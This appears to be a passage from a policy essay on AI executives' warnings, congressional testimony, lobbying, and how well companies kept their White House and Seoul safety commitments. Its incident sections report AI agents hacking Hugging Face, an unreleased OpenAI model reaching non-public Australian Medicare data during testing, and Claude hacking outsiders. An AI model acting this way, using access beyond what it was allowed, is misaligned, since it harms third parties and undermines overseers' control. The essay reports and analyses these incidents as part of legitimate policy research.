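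The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. If only some join, people still have a reason to want a law that covers the rest. Pérez-Urbina notes that 16 leading AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If people think about AI as they do about pollution, a joint promise like that would reduce the pressure for outside rules more than any single executive's essay.

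Voluntary measures can leave the public worse off even when companies carry them out. In an invented example, a law would prevent 50 units of harm and a voluntary programme would prevent 10, with no extra benefit from the programme if the law passes. Without the programme, the law has a 0.6 chance of passing, so the expected harm prevented is 30 units. If the programme cuts that chance to 0.4, the expected figure falls to 26, with 20 from the law and 6 from the programme. The public gains from the programme only if the chance of a law stays above 0.5. A programme that prevented 40 units would be well worth having even at 0.4, so whether a fall in demand for rules is a loss depends on how much the companies actually do.

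People also seem to distinguish between more and less credible voluntary measures. In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) used a Swiss national referendum on companies' conduct abroad, where Swiss law mostly doesn't apply. They ran a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Support fell when companies regulated themselves, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

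This finding suggests that a vague assurance from an AI company would do little to reduce pressure for regulation, and that a detailed safety framework might do more. It is also somewhat more encouraging than Quek's experiments on threats between states, in which about half of participants believed a threat that cost nothing to make. But an initiative can seem credible to voters when a company announces it and still achieve nothing, because few voters will ever check.

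*Greenwashing* means making a company seem kinder to the environment than it is, and critics who expose it might undo the reassurance it gives the public. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* describes an experiment that tested this. Participants read a placebo text, a text about an industry's self-regulation, or the same text followed by an accusation that the self-regulation was greenwashing. The cases came from two real industries. The accusations changed citizens' attitudes, so the effect of a company's claims depends partly on whether people also hear from its critics. According to the paper, survey experiments should be applied to real events with caution, but they can serve as a kind of simulation.

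The environmental experiments are decent evidence that promises can lower demand for rules, but poor evidence that AI executives' warnings do. The experiments concerned programmes in which companies at least undertake to do something. In AI, safety frameworks and promises to test models resemble those programmes much more closely than a chief executive's interview about the end of the world does. Most people also already know that factories pollute, so a programme to reduce emissions doesn't reveal a new danger, whereas an AI executive's warning often does.

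Pressure for rules may also lead companies to make safety promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which activists can boycott a firm and the firm can respond by regulating itself. If there is no government regulator, this option leaves the firm worse off, because activists will keep up an expensive boycott in the hope that the firm gives in. If there is a regulator, the firm benefits from the option. It regulates itself to prevent public regulation, while activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

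If AI companies behave like the firm in this model, they adopt voluntary measures partly because they face the threat of a law. If a company's promise persuaded legislators to drop that threat for good, the company would have one less reason to keep the promise. This is a theoretical prediction, with no estimate of how large the effect would be.

### Talk of extinction as an industry strategy

A stronger version of the critics' claim is that AI companies talk about human extinction because it protects them from regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making. He began with American cigarette executives, who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. AI executives,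 he argued, do something new by drawing attention away from the harm their products already cause and towards much larger harm that might come later.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that threatened the companies' profits, and were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information. In March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. Kayser-Bril points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the one-sentence extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had drawn up in the United States,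 and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

Von der Leyen's speech is the strongest part of this evidence because she combined alarm about AI with confidence in the companies, as the critics' account predicts. But it doesn't show that the alarm caused the confidence, or that she would have wanted a stricter law if executives had said nothing about extinction. Kayser-Bril cites no document that reveals the companies' intentions. He thinks a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza is less likely than a looser process in which executives noticed the story was powerful and used it.

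Critics on the left popularised the idea, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later put forward versions of it, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in late 2024. Obsolete reviewed what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction and found that most had dismissed or avoided the subject, though they should have been eager to raise it if it were good for business. Musk was the only current leader of such a company who had explicitly said that AI might cause extinction. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". When an interviewer raised extinction with Tim Cook of Apple in 2023, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

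Even the moratorium letter had little support among the most powerful people in AI. Of the 19 on Pérez-Urbina's list, only Musk signed it. This seriously weakens the claim that the whole industry adopted a strategy, but it matters less for a claim about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the extinction statement two months later. A company whose main product is advanced AI might gain from making AI sound momentous, while a company that sells advertising or office software might prefer to make it sound safe.

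Zuckerberg seems to have thought that talk of catastrophe would bring regulation closer. Obsolete retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg was afraid that lawmakers would get the impression that companies like Facebook could do the world harm. The story is secondhand and concerns one executive more than a decade ago.

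Altman's 2015 warning predates OpenAI. He and Amodei softened their tone in 2023 and 2024, when their companies had more to lose from regulation, whereas the strategy argument predicts stronger warnings at that point. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete that the founders' concern was usually "quite a genuine concern". But a sincere belief can become useful later, and Kayser-Bril's looser version of the argument requires only that executives noticed the effect of their warnings, whatever their original motive.

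Philosophers have examined the related claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues collected versions of this claim, including ones from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and an editorial in the journal *Nature*. They divided it into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from current problems.

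Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for both the surge in generative AI investment and the fear of AI. Executives in many industries have dominated policy debates without talking about extinction, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes. The researchers added that frightening people about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people would probably want more of it.

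That last point is plausible, but they argued for it without measuring it. They also cite search trends showing that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, but it might have grown faster if executives had talked less about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigns give it a stake in the answer.

California provides a better test of whether talk of catastrophe shields companies from regulation. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models to prevent catastrophes. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, according to Obsolete. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it could hold back innovation and that it ignored the dangers of smaller models. Fear of catastrophe had therefore helped to pass a bill that would have set binding rules, and the companies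 had to fight it. They won by warning about the harm the law could do, without needing to talk about extinction.

The later change in the political climate doesn't fit the strategy argument well. Governments were most active on AI safety in late 2023, when Biden issued his order and 28 countries signed a declaration on the danger of catastrophic harm at a British summit. By early 2025 the Trump administration had replaced that order, and Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety. Pérez-Urbina found that most of the writers he studied became more enthusiastic about technology over the same period. In 2020 Pichai wrote an article headed *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, but in 2025 he wanted policy that dealt with risks "without stymying innovation".

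Governments lost interest in safety rules while leading executives were saying less about danger. Under the strategy argument, the executives should have been saying more. They may have been following the politicians. Pérez-Urbina also points to competition with China and a surge of investment, either of which could have changed what both groups said. The sequence can't show that warnings increase demand for rules, but it makes it hard to attribute the retreat from regulation to warnings.

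Warnings might still affect which rules people ask for. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. People worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which people worried about extinction may regard as useless. Legislators could also write rules that leave current products alone and apply only once AI reaches some future level of capability, although Swoboda and colleagues saw little sign of this by January 2025. In June 2026, Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous deployments, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, but a legislature could grant that power in full and still do nothing about discrimination or deepfakes.

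## What does testimony to legislators change?

Executives' testimony may change which rules legislators support. It may also change a company directly, if legislators make an executive explain something the company did and the company then behaves differently. The effect on companies is harder to trace, and most of the evidence comes from comparing what executives told legislators with how their companies responded to bills.

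### What senators heard and what they repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They included about 15 hours of testimony, on subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. She coded passages of one to six lines, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up, and found three that recurred.

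Speakers at the hearings said that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI was working on tools that might "one day" help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limit. Speakers also described the technology as unstoppable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Speakers also raised national competition. Dally wanted to preserve America's lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

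Leach argues that these ideas make strict rules seem unwise. If the benefits are vast, present harms seem acceptable, and if nobody can stop the technology, a law to slow it seems pointless. She is especially concerned that senators repeated hopes about the future as if they were established facts.

The order of the remarks makes it less likely that senators learned all this from the witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin's list of AI's benefits as an example of a senator accepting the industry's claims. But *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the first hearing (Hendrix, 2023), shows that Durbin gave that list in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal had also mentioned the promise of curing cancer by then. Both men may have picked up these claims from the same companies,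 but not from that day's testimony.

The transcript also complicates Leach's reading of Altman. She quotes him saying that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers, and treats this as part of a case for unfettered development. In the same answer, he said that some systems needed licensing "in a very intense way". Senators did not accept everything the industry told them. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and thought a new agency was unnecessary. Senator Lindsey Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that about what might be the most transformative technology ever.

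In describing her method, Leach writes that 21 people testified, but she later writes that ten of 16 participants represented industry. Her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them only as tech industry and another three as both industry and either academia or AI ethics research. Two more had formerly worked in the industry or held a role there. The industry's share of the 21 was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of those five are counted, and her statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it is too strong.

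The study is a qualitative reading by one scholar. She illustrates each idea with examples but doesn't count how often it came up, and she didn't follow any bill or company afterwards. The study is reasonable evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms, but it provides no evidence about conduct. The longer record of hearings on privacy might reveal more. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of users' control in more than 15 hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. He also found that the Federal Trade Commission often built industry practice into its guidance. Even there, the effect of testimony is difficult to separate from the effect of the lobbying around it.

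### OpenAI's licensing proposal and the bills that followed

Altman made an unusually specific proposal at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said that he loved his current job and that OpenAI would be happy to recommend other people.

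The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch among the supporters of an agency at the hearing. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", both in his words and "in actual actions", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Altman's description of how OpenAI tested its model GPT-4 was a claim about the company's conduct, but the licensing scheme would require action by Congress, which had not created the agency two years later.

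The proposal would also have required little of OpenAI at the time. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do then. He said getting there "may take a long time". Still, IBM refused to endorse licensing, so not every company was willing to support the idea to please a senator.

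Witnesses at the hearing testified under oath, which makes lying about facts riskier but does little to bind anyone to a proposal. Altman said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which the company's records could confirm or disprove. He also proposed a licensing agency, but nobody could use records to prove that he didn't really want one, and he was free to change his mind.

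OpenAI had already been less welcoming to an actual law, the E.U.'s AI Act. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained European Commission documents about the lobbying through freedom of information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials. They were worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as "high risk" and so subject them to strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper to officials that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself. The company asked them to drop an amendment on systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

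The paper also described OpenAI's safety measures at length and implied that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the company boasted of these measures but rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI's approach resembles the use of voluntary measures that Malhotra and colleagues studied in environmental policy, except that OpenAI was addressing officials directly.

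The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high risk. It gave developers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser rules, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have changed the outcome. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

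OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman testified, so it wasn't breaking a promise. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other either, because Altman wanted licences for future systems, while the European rules would have covered products that OpenAI already offered. But he was no more supportive of the AI Act after he testified. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he later said it had no plans to leave.

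California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, was a closer test, because it dealt with the kind of danger Altman had wanted licences for. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He added that a "patchwork of state laws" would be worse for innovation than federal policy, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

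Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement powers to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But his main complaint was about who would regulate AI companies. He did not argue that any particular safety duty was unworkable, and he said OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safe development.

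A preference for federal law fits Altman's testimony, in which he proposed a federal agency. But the federal bills that Kwon endorsed in his letter were much weaker than a licensing scheme. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and the others dealt with research resources and education. As he described them, none would have stopped a company from releasing a model. The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) followed Kwon's letter by two days. Its signatories, who had joined OpenAI to work on safety, warned California's leaders that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping people make biological weapons.

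When Altman next testified to Congress, on 8 May 2025, he put more emphasis on the dangers of regulation and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The hearing was about beating China in AI, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. One asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU into "heavy-handed prior approval" by government, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous", according to an automatic transcript on Coconote. Tech Policy Press summarised this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but the question was only about heavy-handed government approval. Even so, his position had changed a lot since 2023, when he proposed licences and compulsory tests.

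Altman was more reluctant than the other executives at the hearing to endorse a federal role in AI standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records three executives answering yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards by itself.

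When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, because some policy was good. But he added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" (Tech Brew, 2025). This may well be sincere, though he did not say what he had learned. In 2023 he had tied the need for licences to progress towards AGI, so two years of progress should have made them more urgent. The friendly reception suggests that the change did little to hurt his standing with senators, and that his earlier proposal had done little to commit him.

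In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. By then, its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. The incident may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that they had underestimated the danger, and it gave them a reason to seek legislators' goodwill. The call is consistent with Kwon's 2024 argument that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

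### Anthropic and the details of a bill

Anthropic has generally been more willing to support actual bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047, and on the day OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not fully endorse the bill.

In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers. Amodei says that Anthropic played "a key role" in passing it when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous, and that the company argued for a stronger version. He made these claims in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reproduced in autumn 2026. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic favorably, but outsiders can check a company's support for a named bill more easily than its concern about a danger.

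Calvin had criticised two of Anthropic's more recent dealings with Congress, including a letter about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders. The company wrote that the cause was a misconfiguration and that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". According to Calvin, it later walked this back. The explanation matters to legislators because if a badly configured test was the whole problem, a company could fix it without a new law, whereas a model that pursues harmful goals would be a much stronger reason for outside control.

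The other was a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. Calvin said it would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. If Calvin is right, the draft would have granted the blocking power that Amodei asked for in June, but officials could seldom have used it, and states would have been less able to act. thezvi described the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, thezvi did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

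Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the draft better, but argued that the company's sacrifices over the year, including in its work on SB 53, far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. The draft is better evidence than the June essay of what rules Anthropic would accept, because a bill has to define when officials may use a blocking power and an essay can leave that general. Anthropic may have set a high threshold for using the power because it thought Congress would pass nothing stricter, in which case the draft would also reflect its judgement of what could pass.

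### Lobbying and political spending

A company's lobbying spending is a poor guide to which rules it wants, because a lobbyist may charge the same to promote a safety law as to fight one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both clearly seeking more influence in 2024. In disclosures to Congress, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying that year, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000.

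Political donations are easier to interpret because the groups that receive them take sides. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

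Brockman's political donations are his own, so they don't establish what OpenAI wants, but they do show that one of its leaders was paying to oppose state laws. Anthropic donated as a company. Because the donation cost it money, it is stronger evidence than a speech that Anthropic wants regulation, though it doesn't show why Anthropic wants it.

### Questions after an incident

When legislators question a company about something that has already happened, they can ask for dates, decisions and reasons. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation by OpenAI, one of the company's unreleased models gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a publicly available address. These dates come from The Straits Times'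 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later in September.

On 6 October, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on AI in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

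Investigators could check these answers against emails and system logs, which they could not do with a forecast about AGI. Kwon's last admission was also useful to the legislators, because if the government can learn of a breach only when the company chooses to report it, there is a strong argument for requiring such reports.

Kwon described several changes at OpenAI. It now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in ways they were not supposed to. It would immediately notify anyone affected by a breach, even if it had only partial information. He said it had already acted faster in one case, telling the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the week before the hearing. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reported that it was spending over US$500,000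 a day searching some 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Kwon also said the share of its computing power devoted to preventing misalignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

Outsiders can check some of these claims. The New South Wales government can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but only OpenAI knows how it divides up its computing power.

OpenAI had already made some changes before it was questioned in Sydney, so the questions did not cause them, though it may have hurried because it knew the questions were coming. It was also under pressure from press coverage, an Australian government task force and a review of whether the hack had broken Australian law. The Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look back through its training incidents. Anthropic also searched its records after that attack, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that it had reviewed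 "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Anthropic's review suggests that an incident can change what companies do before legislators question them. To isolate the effect of a hearing, researchers would need to compare companies that had to testify with companies that faced similar trouble but did not have to.

Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory incident disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". The Australian government is already considering such a requirement, so the company may soon have to take a position on details such as which incidents it must report, how quickly, and what penalty it would face for failing to report them.

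## How many public promises have been kept?

Researchers have checked two large sets of public promises that AI companies made to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law enforces them. On average, companies have published evidence of doing about half of what they promised the White House, and 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Neither figure is exactly the share of promises kept, because a company can keep a promise without telling anyone, or publish a document and not follow it.

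### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on the models' abilities and limits.

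Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company and indicator, they searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The company got 1 if the documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

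The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Executives' testimony to Congress didn't count because the companies had not initiated it and it was not ongoing.

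Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average score of 17% on this commitment, with 11 companies scoring zero, but their detailed tables give 23% and ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, a software company that gets full marks in the tables because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Giving Palantir zero instead lowers the average to 17%.

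Default points affect other results too. The average score for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies whose models don't produce sound or images got full marks. Half of Palantir's 14 points were default points. Nvidia scored 50%, but without its four default points it would have 11 out of 26, or 42%.

### How one company got a zero

The companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", which would help them notice an employee who might steal or leak a model. To get the point, a company had to have published evidence of such a programme covering its models or AI services. The researchers read each company's main documents, then searched with Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. Two of them scored each company separately, giving a source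 and a quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

Anthropic got 1 because its published security standard indicated that it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI got 0, with the explanation "No evidence found". It earned the other two points for protecting weights, so it scored 67% on that commitment. The missing point lowered its overall score by about three percentage points. Salesforce also got 0 because, although it sells insider threat detection, it had not clearly shown that it used this to protect its own AI systems.

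OpenAI scored zero, but it may well have had a programme that it didn't describe in public. Next to the score, the researchers cite a 2024 article called *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*, but their rules excluded press reports as evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so silence about the rest did not break a promise. Companies also have a good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their weights. The point Anthropic received is weak evidence that it kept its promise, since it shows that a programme existed but not that it was robust.

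Some of the zeros may be for models that the promises did not cover. The companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments only for models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others available at the time. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not it was that powerful.

Other promises were too vague to score with much confidence. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta got this point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or 24%, compared with about half if they had answered yes or no at random. The team attributed much of the disagreement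 to the wording of the commitments.

The scores also can't show that a promise caused what a company did. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because it belonged to a technology task force, but the source is a 2019 announcement, from four years before Salesforce signed. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise anyway.

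Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. To estimate what the promises changed, they would have needed to score the same companies before they signed, and similar companies that never signed.

### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, a promise that was much easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

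Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a framework. The list stood as follows in December 2025.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
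| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No safety framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Relying on METR's list, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 companies failed to honour their commitment. Six clearly failed. IBM and Samsung are more arguable cases, because IBM summarised how it already governed AI and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the three Chinese companies that signed, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a framework.

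The total appears not to have changed since. *Silent Revision* (2026), a September paper on how developers change their published frameworks, also counts 12 developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. In November 2025 the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list and the institute's own later finding contradict that entry.

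The Seoul promise probably caused some companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic had already published its framework in September 2023, before the promise. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the French summit, although xAI's was only a draft. If they had all been planning to publish anyway, they probably wouldn't have chosen the same few days. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a framework, so new ones are weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

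The companies also promised much more than publishing a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice from every rival would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder still. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI as having "substantially implemented" its framework, based on the company's own survey response. The following July the institute concluded that xAI had no procedure for using its thresholds in deployment decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework while its promise not to deploy dangerous models has little force.

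### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI made a much more precise promise on 5 July 2023. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to working out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is a frontier developer's scarcest resource. OpenAI also announced a new team to do the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

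Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Kwon replied that OpenAI had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company over several years, not for a single team. Altman also said publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to company-wide safety work.

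In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives Kwon some support. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make its products safer. If OpenAI can count those efforts towards the 20%, it might keep the promise by relabelling work it was already doing.

Fortune's report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had promised the research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be provided over four years. Spread evenly, that would have been only about 4% by the time the team closed ten months later, so the team could have received far less than 20% and still been on schedule. The announcement didn't say whether OpenAI would spread the computing power evenly. The refusals that Fortune described and OpenAI's decision to close the team with more than three years left are better reasons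 for doubt.

Altman's version also changed what the percentage referred to. The 2023 promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, which is a fixed amount, while Altman's was a share of its "computing resources", which could grow with the company. Because OpenAI has grown so much, the "low double-digit percentage" that Kwon later gave the Australian inquiry is probably more computing power than the 2023 promise. It sounds lower than the 20% Altman described, but he was talking about safety work in general and Kwon only about preventing misalignment. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these promises it has kept without seeing its records, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

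### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders could check Google's White House promise on public reporting much more easily, even though it included no percentage. The company had promised to publish a report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model it released to the public. Wang and colleagues gave Google six of the seven points for public reporting, based on its earlier Gemini models.

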